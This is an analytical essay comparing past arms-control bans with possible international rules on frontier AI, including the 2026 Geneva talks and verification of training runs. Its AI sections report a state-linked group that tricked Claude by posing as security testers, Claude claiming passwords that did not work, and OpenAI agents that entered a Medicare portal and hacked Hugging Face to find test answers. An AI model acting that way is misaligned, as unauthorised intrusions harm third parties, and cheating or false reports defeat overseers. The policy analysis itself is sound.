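The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the nearest equivalent to a ban on worms, because diseases such as plague and smallpox spread between people and an attacker cannot steer them once they are released. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This definition depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep plague bacteria for work on a vaccine. A treaty on worms could have made the same allowance for security researchers.

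The convention has no inspections. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. States have therefore accepted at least one ban they couldn't check.

The Biological Weapons Convention began with an American decision. Soon after taking office in 1969, President Nixon ordered a policy review, which Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) records as the first in more than 15 years. The United States then had a stockpile of biological weapons, intended under its doctrine to deter a biological attack or allow a response in kind. On 25 November Nixon announced that the country would give up these weapons completely and destroy the stockpile. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, gave their "massive,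 unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" as a reason. Critics of NotPetya described it in much the same way in 2017.

Nixon also had a private reason, according to *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* (Power, 2003). He was convinced that biological weapons had little military utility for the United States. The weather could ruin an attack, and victims would take days to fall ill. Nuclear weapons were a faster and more reliable way to retaliate. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the administration, also argued that the United States had no interest in helping to develop a cheap means of mass killing that poorer countries could copy.

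The weapons might still have worked. American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that they could affect very large areas, but they were judged to add little to what a nuclear power already had.

Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because the same president decided policy on them and on biological weapons on the same day. The order that carried out his decision, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), abolished the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and treated the two programmes separately. The United States promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept a stockpile for retaliation. Most states agreed to ban chemical weapons only in 1993, in a treaty with the inspections described earlier. The United States therefore gave up biological weapons, which it valued less, without any checks, and accepted checks when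 it gave up chemical weapons much later. Coe and Vaynman's formula would predict this, since a state gains less from cheating when the weapon has little value.

If past harm had determined the order of the bans, states would have banned chemical weapons completely before biological ones. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (October 1969), a government paper, says nobody was known to have used biological agents in modern war, but lists several countries that had used lethal chemical agents, from the First World War to Yemen in the 1960s. The claim about biological agents was wrong, because Japan had spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, but few people in the West knew much about that. States banned biological weapons completely without a recent, widely recognised disaster.

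The United States gave up almost nothing by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, because it had already decided to renounce biological weapons. According to a U.S. State Department history, that decision was unilateral and was meant to prepare the way for a treaty. Britain had suggested in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Soviet Union accepted this in 1971.

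On this evidence, a government can accept an unverified ban on a weapon it doesn't value. By the same reasoning, the United States should have been willing to accept a ban on uncontained worms. The biological weapons case differed because the United States had publicly given up the weapons, and somebody then offered a narrow text banning them. Nobody is known to have taken either step for worms.

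Biological weapons also provoke more public revulsion than self-spreading code. People have long feared disease as a weapon, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited its use in war, but few people feel that way about a program that wipes disks. This could partly explain why states accepted binding rules on biological weapons and not on self-spreading code, even if governments valued both equally little.

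### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and broke it. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid a large part of a weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it through the convention. President Yeltsin finally acknowledged the programme in 1992.

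A simple self-interest explanation would predict that a state that valued biological weapons as highly as the Soviet Union did would refuse the ban. The Soviet Union signed because signing restrained only those who intended to comply. Owning a weapon therefore best predicts refusal among governments that expect to keep their promises, or to be caught if they break them.

The Soviet case also supports those who distrusted Russia's cyber proposals. Russia introduced its first resolution on information security only six years after Yeltsin's admission. An American official who remembered Biopreparat had good reason to doubt another ban that nobody could check, even if he didn't particularly want to keep worms. Records of the American discussions in 1998 would be needed to show whether anybody argued this way at the time.

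Negotiators spent several years on a protocol to add declarations and on-site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would risk exposing secrets about defence work and commercial research. But it stayed in the convention. The United States could apparently tolerate poor verification when it had already given up the weapon for its own reasons.

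### Landmines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions both kill civilians long after a battle. A mine stays live until somebody steps on it, and a cluster munition scatters small bombs, some of which fail to explode until a farmer or child disturbs them. In the 1990s the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. The harm was visible, it went on for decades, and no technical team could contain it within a week. If states have no treaty on worms mainly because worms do little harm, they should have agreed easily to a treaty on mines.

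Many states have agreed to ban weapons without the main military powers. In 1997 Canada invited governments to Ottawa to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. They had negotiated it outside the UN's usual disarmament forum, where one state can block a text. A similar process led to the ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The mine treaty has about 160 members and the cluster munitions treaty about 110. Britain and France joined both, while the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

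American policy on mines closely followed the military's needs. The Clinton administration supported the aim of a ban, but it wanted exceptions for South Korea, where mines formed part of the defences against the North, and for mines that protect anti-tank minefields. The other governments refused these exceptions, and the United States did not sign. Heavy casualties persuaded most states to accept a ban, but they didn't persuade major military powers to give up weapons they still wanted.

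The members' behaviour supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the mine ban because they feared a Russian attack. These governments had come to see mines as more useful, although verification was no harder than before and mines were no less cruel. They were also unwilling to go without a weapon that Russia kept.

The powers did accept one binding rule on mines. A 1996 protocol to the UN's treaty on certain conventional weapons limits the design of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% of them must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all joined the protocol.

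The mine rule is close to one that drafters could have written for worms, because it lets the major powers keep their weapon but requires an expiry date. The comparison isn't perfect, because mines had caused enormous harm by 1996 and negotiators could add the rule to an existing treaty. Still, the mine rule makes it hard to argue that the major powers would never accept a binding design limit on a weapon they use.

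The Pentagon could easily drop a similar limit because no treaty required it. In 2008 it decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bombs unexploded. In 2017 it abandoned the deadline because it didn't have enough replacements.

Mines raise another difficulty for the self-interest explanation. About 160 countries made a treaty even though the major powers refused to join, so the powers' refusal alone can't explain why there is no treaty on worms. The low number of deaths from worms probably matters a lot too. The campaign against mines had thousands of survivors with missing limbs to speak for it, and governments with minefields on their own territory, but worms produced no comparable movement. A treaty among countries that had never released a worm would also have protected them very little from the few that had.

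### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

The 2015 deal between the United States and China forbade each government to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, as quoted by Litwak and King. The purpose of the theft mattered more than the method. A Chinese unit that copied the design of an American jet engine would have broken the promise if it did so to help a Chinese manufacturer, but not if it did so for the Chinese air force.

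The pledge required the United States to give up nothing that it admitted doing, since a 2014 presidential directive already barred its intelligence agencies from collecting trade secrets to help American companies compete. The pledge did not cover the kinds of spying that the United States did practise. Three months earlier, it had emerged that Chinese hackers had taken personal data on about 22 million current and former federal employees. Litwak and King report that the administration blamed China only in private, partly because a public accusation might have required it to disclose details of its own capabilities. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, reportedly expressed grudging admiration and said American agencies would do the same.

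China's motives are less clear. It faced possible sanctions and may have given up something valuable to avoid them. But some experts told reporters that the promise matched earlier Chinese statements, which China had made while the theft continued. If so, Chinese leaders may also have expected to give up little.

The two governments made a deal even though attackers were hard to trace, private companies owned the networks and nobody had died. But the deal was only a political promise, and governments had accepted voluntary norms on some uses of worms the same year. The pledge is good evidence of which subjects the powers were willing to discuss, but it reveals little about why they refused binding law.

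### Predictions and outcomes

Four cases are too few to rank six explanations. Any two of them differ in more than one way, including the decade, relations between the powers and who was in office. They are also not a random sample, since people remember successful treaties better than drafts that nobody took up. Two or three causes working together could also fit every case.

A single case such as the biological convention can disprove the claim that states never accept a ban they can't verify, but it can't show that poor verification made no difference to the talks on information weapons. None of these cases shows what American or Russian diplomats would have done with a short text on worms. The reasoning can also become circular, because outsiders judge how much a government values a weapon partly by whether it gives the weapon up. This is less of a problem for biological weapons than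 for most, because the evidence includes the government's reasons as well as its decision.

These comparisons give some support to the explanation that the proposals themselves were bad, which is usually treated as a pretext. Each agreement had a fairly narrow subject, whereas Russia's proposed ban on information weapons covered everything from worms to foreign broadcasting. Only the treaties on mines and cluster munitions are clear evidence against this explanation, because the major powers rejected them even though they were narrow.

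The table gives the simplest prediction of each explanation, taken alone. A defender could adjust most of them.

| Explanation | Cybercrime conventions | Biological weapons | Landmines and cluster munitions | 2015 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers protect tools they value | A treaty that exempts governments | The United States joins, the Soviet Union refuses | The main powers stay out | The United States agrees, China only under pressure |
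| Breaches are hard to trace or check | No treaty, or a weak one | No treaty | No ban on stockpiles | No deal |
| Private companies own the networks or plants | No treaty | No inspections of companies | No obstacle | No deal |
| Too few people died | No treaty | No treaty | A treaty with the powers in it | No deal |
| Technical teams contained the harm quickly | No treaty | No clear prediction | A treaty with the powers in it | No clear prediction |
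| The proposals were too broad or insincere | A treaty, if the text stays narrow | A treaty, if the powers trust one another enough | A treaty with the powers in it | A deal |
| What happened | Binding treaties that leave state agencies free; few ratifications so far of the UN one | Both joined a ban without inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated | Complete bans without the United States, Russia or China, which accepted a design rule on mines | A political promise that left ordinary spying alone |

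## Do governments value frontier AI as they valued worms?

The history of biological weapons and landmines suggests that governments give up weapons they don't value and keep the ones they do. The same reasoning should give a prediction about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. But the prediction depends on what a rule would limit, and proposals to "regulate AI" can mean at least three different things:

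- Offensive use: a rule could forbid governments to use AI for certain purposes, such as attacking people without human approval or breaking into another country's power grid.
- Frontier capability: a rule could limit how capable any model may become, for instance by capping the computing power that a developer may use to train it.
- Loss of control: this is a situation in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. A rule could forbid the release of systems that are likely to do this, or oblige developers to prevent it.

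Three possible rules for frontier AI have rough equivalents for worms. Limits on offensive use resemble limits on hostile hacking. A cap on capability resembles a ban on holding exploits, because both would take away something that serves many purposes. A rule on loss of control resembles a ban on releasing worms that nobody can contain. If governments want powerful AI but have no use for AI that disobeys them, the self-interest explanation predicts that they will resist limits on offensive use and capability but accept a rule on loss of control.

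### What governments want AI for

American officials openly say they want to lead in AI. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), a speech prepared for the UN's First Committee in October 2025, commits the country to leading on AI and integrating it into the armed forces. In January 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI Acceleration Strategy. According to the think tank Al Habtoor Research Centre, the strategy is meant to entrench American military dominance by quickly adding AI to combat, intelligence and administration.

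The Pentagon also awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in June and July 2025. In the same period, Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security agencies and said that some agencies were already using them. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has used Claude in the war against Iran, and that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025.

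In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in August 2025 it published targets for spreading AI through the whole economy. Its military planners have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up most of what an army does. Britain has similar but smaller ambitions. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 recommended a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing capacity for AI by 2030. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a network by 2027 that would use AI to help connect sensors with weapons.

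Governments exaggerate in their strategy documents, and a contract worth up to $200 million is small next to the price of a warship. But they want frontier AI for far more purposes than they ever wanted worms. One general-purpose model can translate intercepted messages, write software, plan supplies and look for flaws in an enemy's code. A cap on its capability would affect all of these uses, including the harmless ones.

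### AI in state hacking

The best-documented case of a state using frontier AI to hack comes from Anthropic, which sells the model involved, Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group disguised its attacks as legitimate security testing to get Claude to carry them out against about thirty targets, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at a few points in each intrusion, for instance to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. China denies sponsoring hackers, and the attribution depends on Anthropic's own account.

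The hackers evidently wanted an assistant that worked fast under supervision. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An AI system that acted on its own was a nuisance to the hackers.

There is much less public evidence about American and British use of AI in hacking, probably more because the two governments keep it secret than because they hold back. Both have said they will carry out more offensive cyber operations, and they are likely to use their best software in them.

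It is less clear how much AI will help attackers overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker, nine that it favours the defender, and 48 claims about what makes cyber conflict distinctive, then considers how advances in AI might change each one. Lohn found no single answer, because AI would strengthen some advantages on both sides, weaken others and leave some unchanged.

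This uncertainty doesn't make governments more willing to accept a limit on capability. Lohn points out that governments also defend their countries by entering rivals' networks, to learn what attacks are coming or disrupt one in progress. A government that expects AI to favour defence will want the best model, and one that expects it to favour attack will fear having a worse model than its rivals.

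### Does anyone want AI that escapes control?

No government is known to want an AI system that its own operators cannot stop, and several have promised to keep people in charge. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise probably required little sacrifice, since a leader who handed the decision to a machine would be giving up his own power. It is therefore good evidence that governments don't value uncontrolled AI, but poor evidence that they would accept a rule against it that required them to give up something they wanted.

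A year later, the UN First Committee voted on the same subject, approving a Mexican resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The three Western powers had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, so they were more likely objecting to the General Assembly discussing their command systems than supporting AI control of launches.

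Armies have a use for something that resembles loss of control. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. The drone can then continue if jamming cuts the radio link, but its operator may be unable to call it back, much as nobody could call off Stuxnet on a controller it had already infected. This fits only half of the definition of loss of control, because the drone is still attacking a target that a person chose, as its operator authorised.

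A treaty requiring a working off switch in every military AI system would therefore take away something armies value, just as a compulsory kill switch would have made worms less useful against isolated networks. But armies would lose nothing they value under a treaty against systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

In November 2026 governments had a chance to start negotiating a binding rule on the military use of AI. From 16 November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the design rule on mines, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse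 in Geneva* (2026), which relays the *Guardian*, says the seven countries wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

Most governments favoured binding rules. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, counts around 100 supporters and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which counts 130 supporters worldwide and only about a dozen opponents. But the convention works by consensus, so the size of the majority made no difference.

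The United States instead proposed non-binding guidelines, to be drafted over five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia held up the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand that no other state supported.

The fullest account of what happened next is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so he has a side, but his account of the drafts is specific:

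1. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol, to be finished by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". Another sentence suggested that the result would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only where necessary.
3. On Friday the text became a "framework protocol", which apparently nobody could define, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
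4. At about two on Saturday morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would bind anyone. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

The work is due to end by 2028, and any one country can still block a binding result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to an AP report carried by WFTV.

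It is hard to divide the blame between the United States and Russia. Løvold names both in his title and says both weakened the text during the week, but he attributes the last objections to Russia alone. One country's refusal was enough to block the final compromise, so it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked it by itself.

Russia's stance on autonomous weapons makes it harder to take its cyber proposals at face value. It has campaigned since 1998 for binding rules on information weapons, but in Geneva it would not accept the word "negotiate" for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia uses drones heavily in Ukraine, and a rule on autonomy could restrict a weapon it wants for that war. This fits the view that each power favours limits that would fall mainly on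 its rivals.

The talks are good evidence that some major powers protect offensive uses of AI, but much weaker evidence about loss of control. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had asked for a ban on weapons that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Such a ban would be close to a rule on loss of control, and armies would have less reason to object to it than to a ban on autonomous attacks. But the conference did not vote on it separately. It was one part of a wider treaty, as worms were one part of Russia's ban on information weapons, and the text that might have led to it disappeared with the rest.

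### American objections to the UN

The United States also turned down proposals that would have required almost nothing of it. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI by 163 votes to 5. Its main practical result was a three-day informal meeting. The United States had supported a similar resolution the year before, but it voted against this one. Its delegation argued that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty", according to Bjertén and Varella. The United States did not attend the meeting, held in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare (2026).

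The same change occurred outside the UN. In 2023 the Biden administration issued its own Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary commitments. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) says the declaration was meant to spell out what counts as irresponsible behaviour by states. In 2024 the United States joined more than 60 countries in signing another voluntary text in Seoul. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States refused to sign at the next summit in the series, in Spain, as did China, Russia and Israel.

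Jin Liang, a journalist at the *Beijing Daily*, gave the self-interest explanation for the American refusal to sign the military AI declaration in Spain. He wrote, as quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, that Washington feared international rules would slow its military's use of AI and erode its lead. He may be right, but China didn't sign either, and the declaration was voluntary, so signing it would not have forced either country to slow down.

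The Biden administration already had plenty of military interest in AI, but between the Seoul summit and the later refusals the American government changed, and so did its attitude to international bodies. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). The next day the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of control. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In October the United States told the First Committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence", the administration's term for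 AI, in the military domain (PressAfrik).

These statements are objections to the forum as much as to any limit. A wish to protect weapons would explain staying away from an informal meeting only if a government feared that talk would lead to rules, as American officials said they did. Even so, the refusal was only partial. The UN's disarmament research institute opened a centre on AI and security in 2026 with money from all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. The centre is working on voluntary guidelines.

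### What the United States and China agreed

Outside the UN, the Trump administration has been willing to discuss control of AI with China, its main rival. Negotiators raised the subject during trade consultations in September 2026, and the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive. After Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

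Describing the aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

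The wording is vague. "Major" could exclude most drone strikes, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan the night before. Bessent was also speaking on television, summarising a private conversation. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a Chinese version that is broader and even less specific, in which Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control.

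Still, the two governments chose to discuss incidents, testing and human control, not how capable their models should be. They kept competing on capability. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

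The self-interest explanation predicts roughly this pattern, which resembles the 2015 deal on trade secrets. The commitments are political promises, and neither government has offered to make any of them binding.

### Companies that ask to slow down

Some of the companies that build frontier AI want limits on its pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

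In 2017, Microsoft asked governments to restrain themselves through a Digital Geneva Convention. Amodei's proposal would restrain his own company, which makes it harder to dismiss as self-serving, although a coordinated slowdown could also suit companies that are already ahead. Anthropic's only unilateral step was to accept evaluators. It did not promise to slow down while its competitors carried on, so companies have much the same problem as governments.

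The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it calls for the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it places no limits on the government's own use of AI. The government would have had little reason to arrange the accord if it saw no danger in uncontrolled AI, but it chose a form that left its suppliers free to continue developing AI as fast as they could.

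### Can a rule on loss of control leave the rest alone?

So far the evidence fits the prediction fairly well. Governments protect the use and capability of AI, and they endorse human control when asked. But the comparison with worms does not hold for what a rule on loss of control would have to restrict.

A ban on uncontained worms would have left other hacking alone, because a worm's designers choose whether to limit it. Loss of control over an AI system is normally a failure. Developers cannot fully predict what a trained model will do or add code that guarantees it will obey, and they may discover that it ignores its limits only after it has done so. A rule against this failure therefore has to regulate what leads to it, including some things that governments want.

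The possible rules differ a great deal in what they would cost:

| Rule | What a government would give up | Closest rule for worms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may deliberately release AI that copies itself without limit | Almost nothing | A ban on releasing uncontained worms |
| A state must pay for the damage if its AI system escapes | Money, and some freedom to take risks | Compensation for a worm's victims |
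| Developers must test and contain a model before anyone uses it | Time, and some secrecy about military models | A review of each worm before launch |
| Nobody may train or use a model without showing that they can control it | Possibly the most capable models | A ban on research into exploits |

Governments could accept the least restrictive of these rules as easily as a ban on uncontained worms, but that rule would miss most of the danger, because few people expect anyone to release a powerful AI system on purpose. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company in July 2026, nobody had released them. A rule to prevent escapes during testing would have to cover how developers train and test models, well before a government or anyone else decides to use one.

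A delay hurts a government less if its rivals accept it too. Suppose, for illustration, that American laboratories are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a rule adds two months of testing to every new model. If only the Americans obey, their lead falls to four months, but if both countries obey, the lead stays at six and each army gets its new models two months later. A government might therefore accept a rule that also binds its rivals but refuse to follow it alone. It would need to know that its rivals were doing the tests. Verifying that is harder than checking a captured worm for limits on its targets, and Vaynman and Volpe's argument about technologies with many hidden uses applies to AI at least as well as to code.

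A government may risk losing control of a model even though it doesn't want that to happen. Suppose that using a new model early is worth 10 to a country, and there is a 5% chance that the model escapes and does damage of 300 worldwide, 60 of it at home. The country's own expected loss is 3, so it goes ahead. The world's expected loss is 15, which is more than the country gains. A binding rule would help because each government, left to itself, ignores the harm to others, as those who released NotPetya did. Most uses of worms had a harmless substitute, so governments had little to gain by taking the risk, but the most capable model has no equally good substitute.

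Some of this may be too pessimistic. Containing a worm mostly limited what its author could reach, but armies need software that follows orders, so containing and controlling AI can also make it more useful. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN institute that opened the new centre, told reporters that companies' design decisions determine whether military AI is reliable and predictable, Boston 25 News reports. A general who has seen a model invent passwords may want more testing, whatever a treaty requires. A government could therefore accept some of the more expensive rules because it wants reliable AI anyway.

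Governments could also sign binding law on AI while exempting themselves, as they did in the cybercrime conventions. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a binding treaty that the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, excludes national defence and doesn't oblige its members to cover activities that protect national security. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* observes that general frameworks for AI have largely sidestepped the military.

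An exemption for governments would weaken a rule on loss of control more than it weakened the law on hacking. A state can prosecute criminals who release worms without restricting its intelligence agency's own. But the Pentagon uses versions of the same models that companies sell to everyone else, so a rule that covered training would also limit the military's supply. If the rule exempted models that a government wants for defence, it might exempt most frontier models.

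Whether a government stops therefore depends largely on how likely it thinks loss of control is. In the invented example, the country would stop on its own once the chance of an escape passed one in six, because its own expected loss would then exceed 10. The world would be better off if it stopped at one in thirty. Geiss said it is difficult to tell at which point people are "actually really losing control". As long as that point is hard to identify, a government that values frontier AI can choose a low estimate without obviously being wrong.

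## Do the other explanations apply to frontier AI?

A government can choose a low estimate of the chance of losing control of AI only while little evidence contradicts it. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided some contrary evidence. Both involved AI agents run by OpenAI. Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

On 18 June, one of these agents was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Between 11 and 13 July, agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. OpenAI had not authorised either intrusion and didn't know about them in time to stop them, so both count as small-scale loss of control.

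The incidents also help show whether the other explanations for the lack of a treaty on worms would apply to a treaty on AI.

### Who was responsible?

Governments took seven or eight months to formally blame other states for WannaCry and NotPetya, but OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents nine days after it began.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not who was running them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) left open whether the attacker had used a company's hosted model or one that anybody could download. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

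According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led its staff to files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

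Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI by following the server name. But it got a quick answer because OpenAI kept records, searched them and admitted what it found. OpenAI also had records of the Medicare intrusion, but didn't discover the intrusion in them until August. A government whose military model escaped might search just as slowly, and would have much less reason to admit anything.

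Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Earlier warnings inside OpenAI, which the company described in its own report, fell outside that period.

Openly released models would make attribution harder. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, so the developer has no record of what it does. Hugging Face used such a model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack, partly to keep sensitive data on its own systems, and an attacker would get the same privacy. Anthropic could describe the Chinese-linked spying campaign of 2025 because the hackers used its service, but it would probably have seen nothing if they had run a downloaded model.

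Lohn distinguishes a world in which developers control access to advanced AI from one in which models and agents have spread widely. For hacking, the second may not be far off. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that openly released models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, models that anyone can download will match the hacking skills of July 2026's leading models sometime between November 2026 and February 2027. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased prototype, so an openly released equivalent may take longer.

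Finding out whose agent it was also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that deputy prime minister Richard Marles said the Medicare incident raised the question of whether somebody had broken that law. But OpenAI says it did not intend the intrusion, and the Budapest convention's offence of illegal access requires intent. Someone who writes a worm at least chooses to release it. A treaty on AI would have to make states answerable for accidents in order to cover the incidents that have actually happened.

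The difficulty of attribution is therefore a weaker reason for refusing a treaty on AI than one on worms, as long as the most dangerous models run on their developers' computers. A duty to keep records and report incidents quickly would weaken this reason further. If openly released models catch up, attribution will be about as hard as for worms, perhaps harder, because many more people will be capable of a serious attack.

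### Can anyone check?

A programmer can write a worm on a laptop, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would need about 8,000 years. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 32,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would use about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

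The numbers are illustrative, but a site of that size needs a large electricity supply, special buildings and many chips from a handful of manufacturers. Other governments can look for these without breaking into a network. A rule on very large training runs would therefore be easier to check than a ban on possessing worms.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, however. The same chips can train a forbidden model, run a permitted one or forecast the weather. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to check without exposing the owner's secrets, and describe six largely independent approaches for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protections. The researchers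 think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but some of the technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested.

This partly answers the objection that an inspector must see either too little to catch cheats or too much for the host to accept. For example, a device that reported only how much computing a site had done would not have to reveal the model. Both governments would still have to trust the device and believe that the other side had no undeclared sites.

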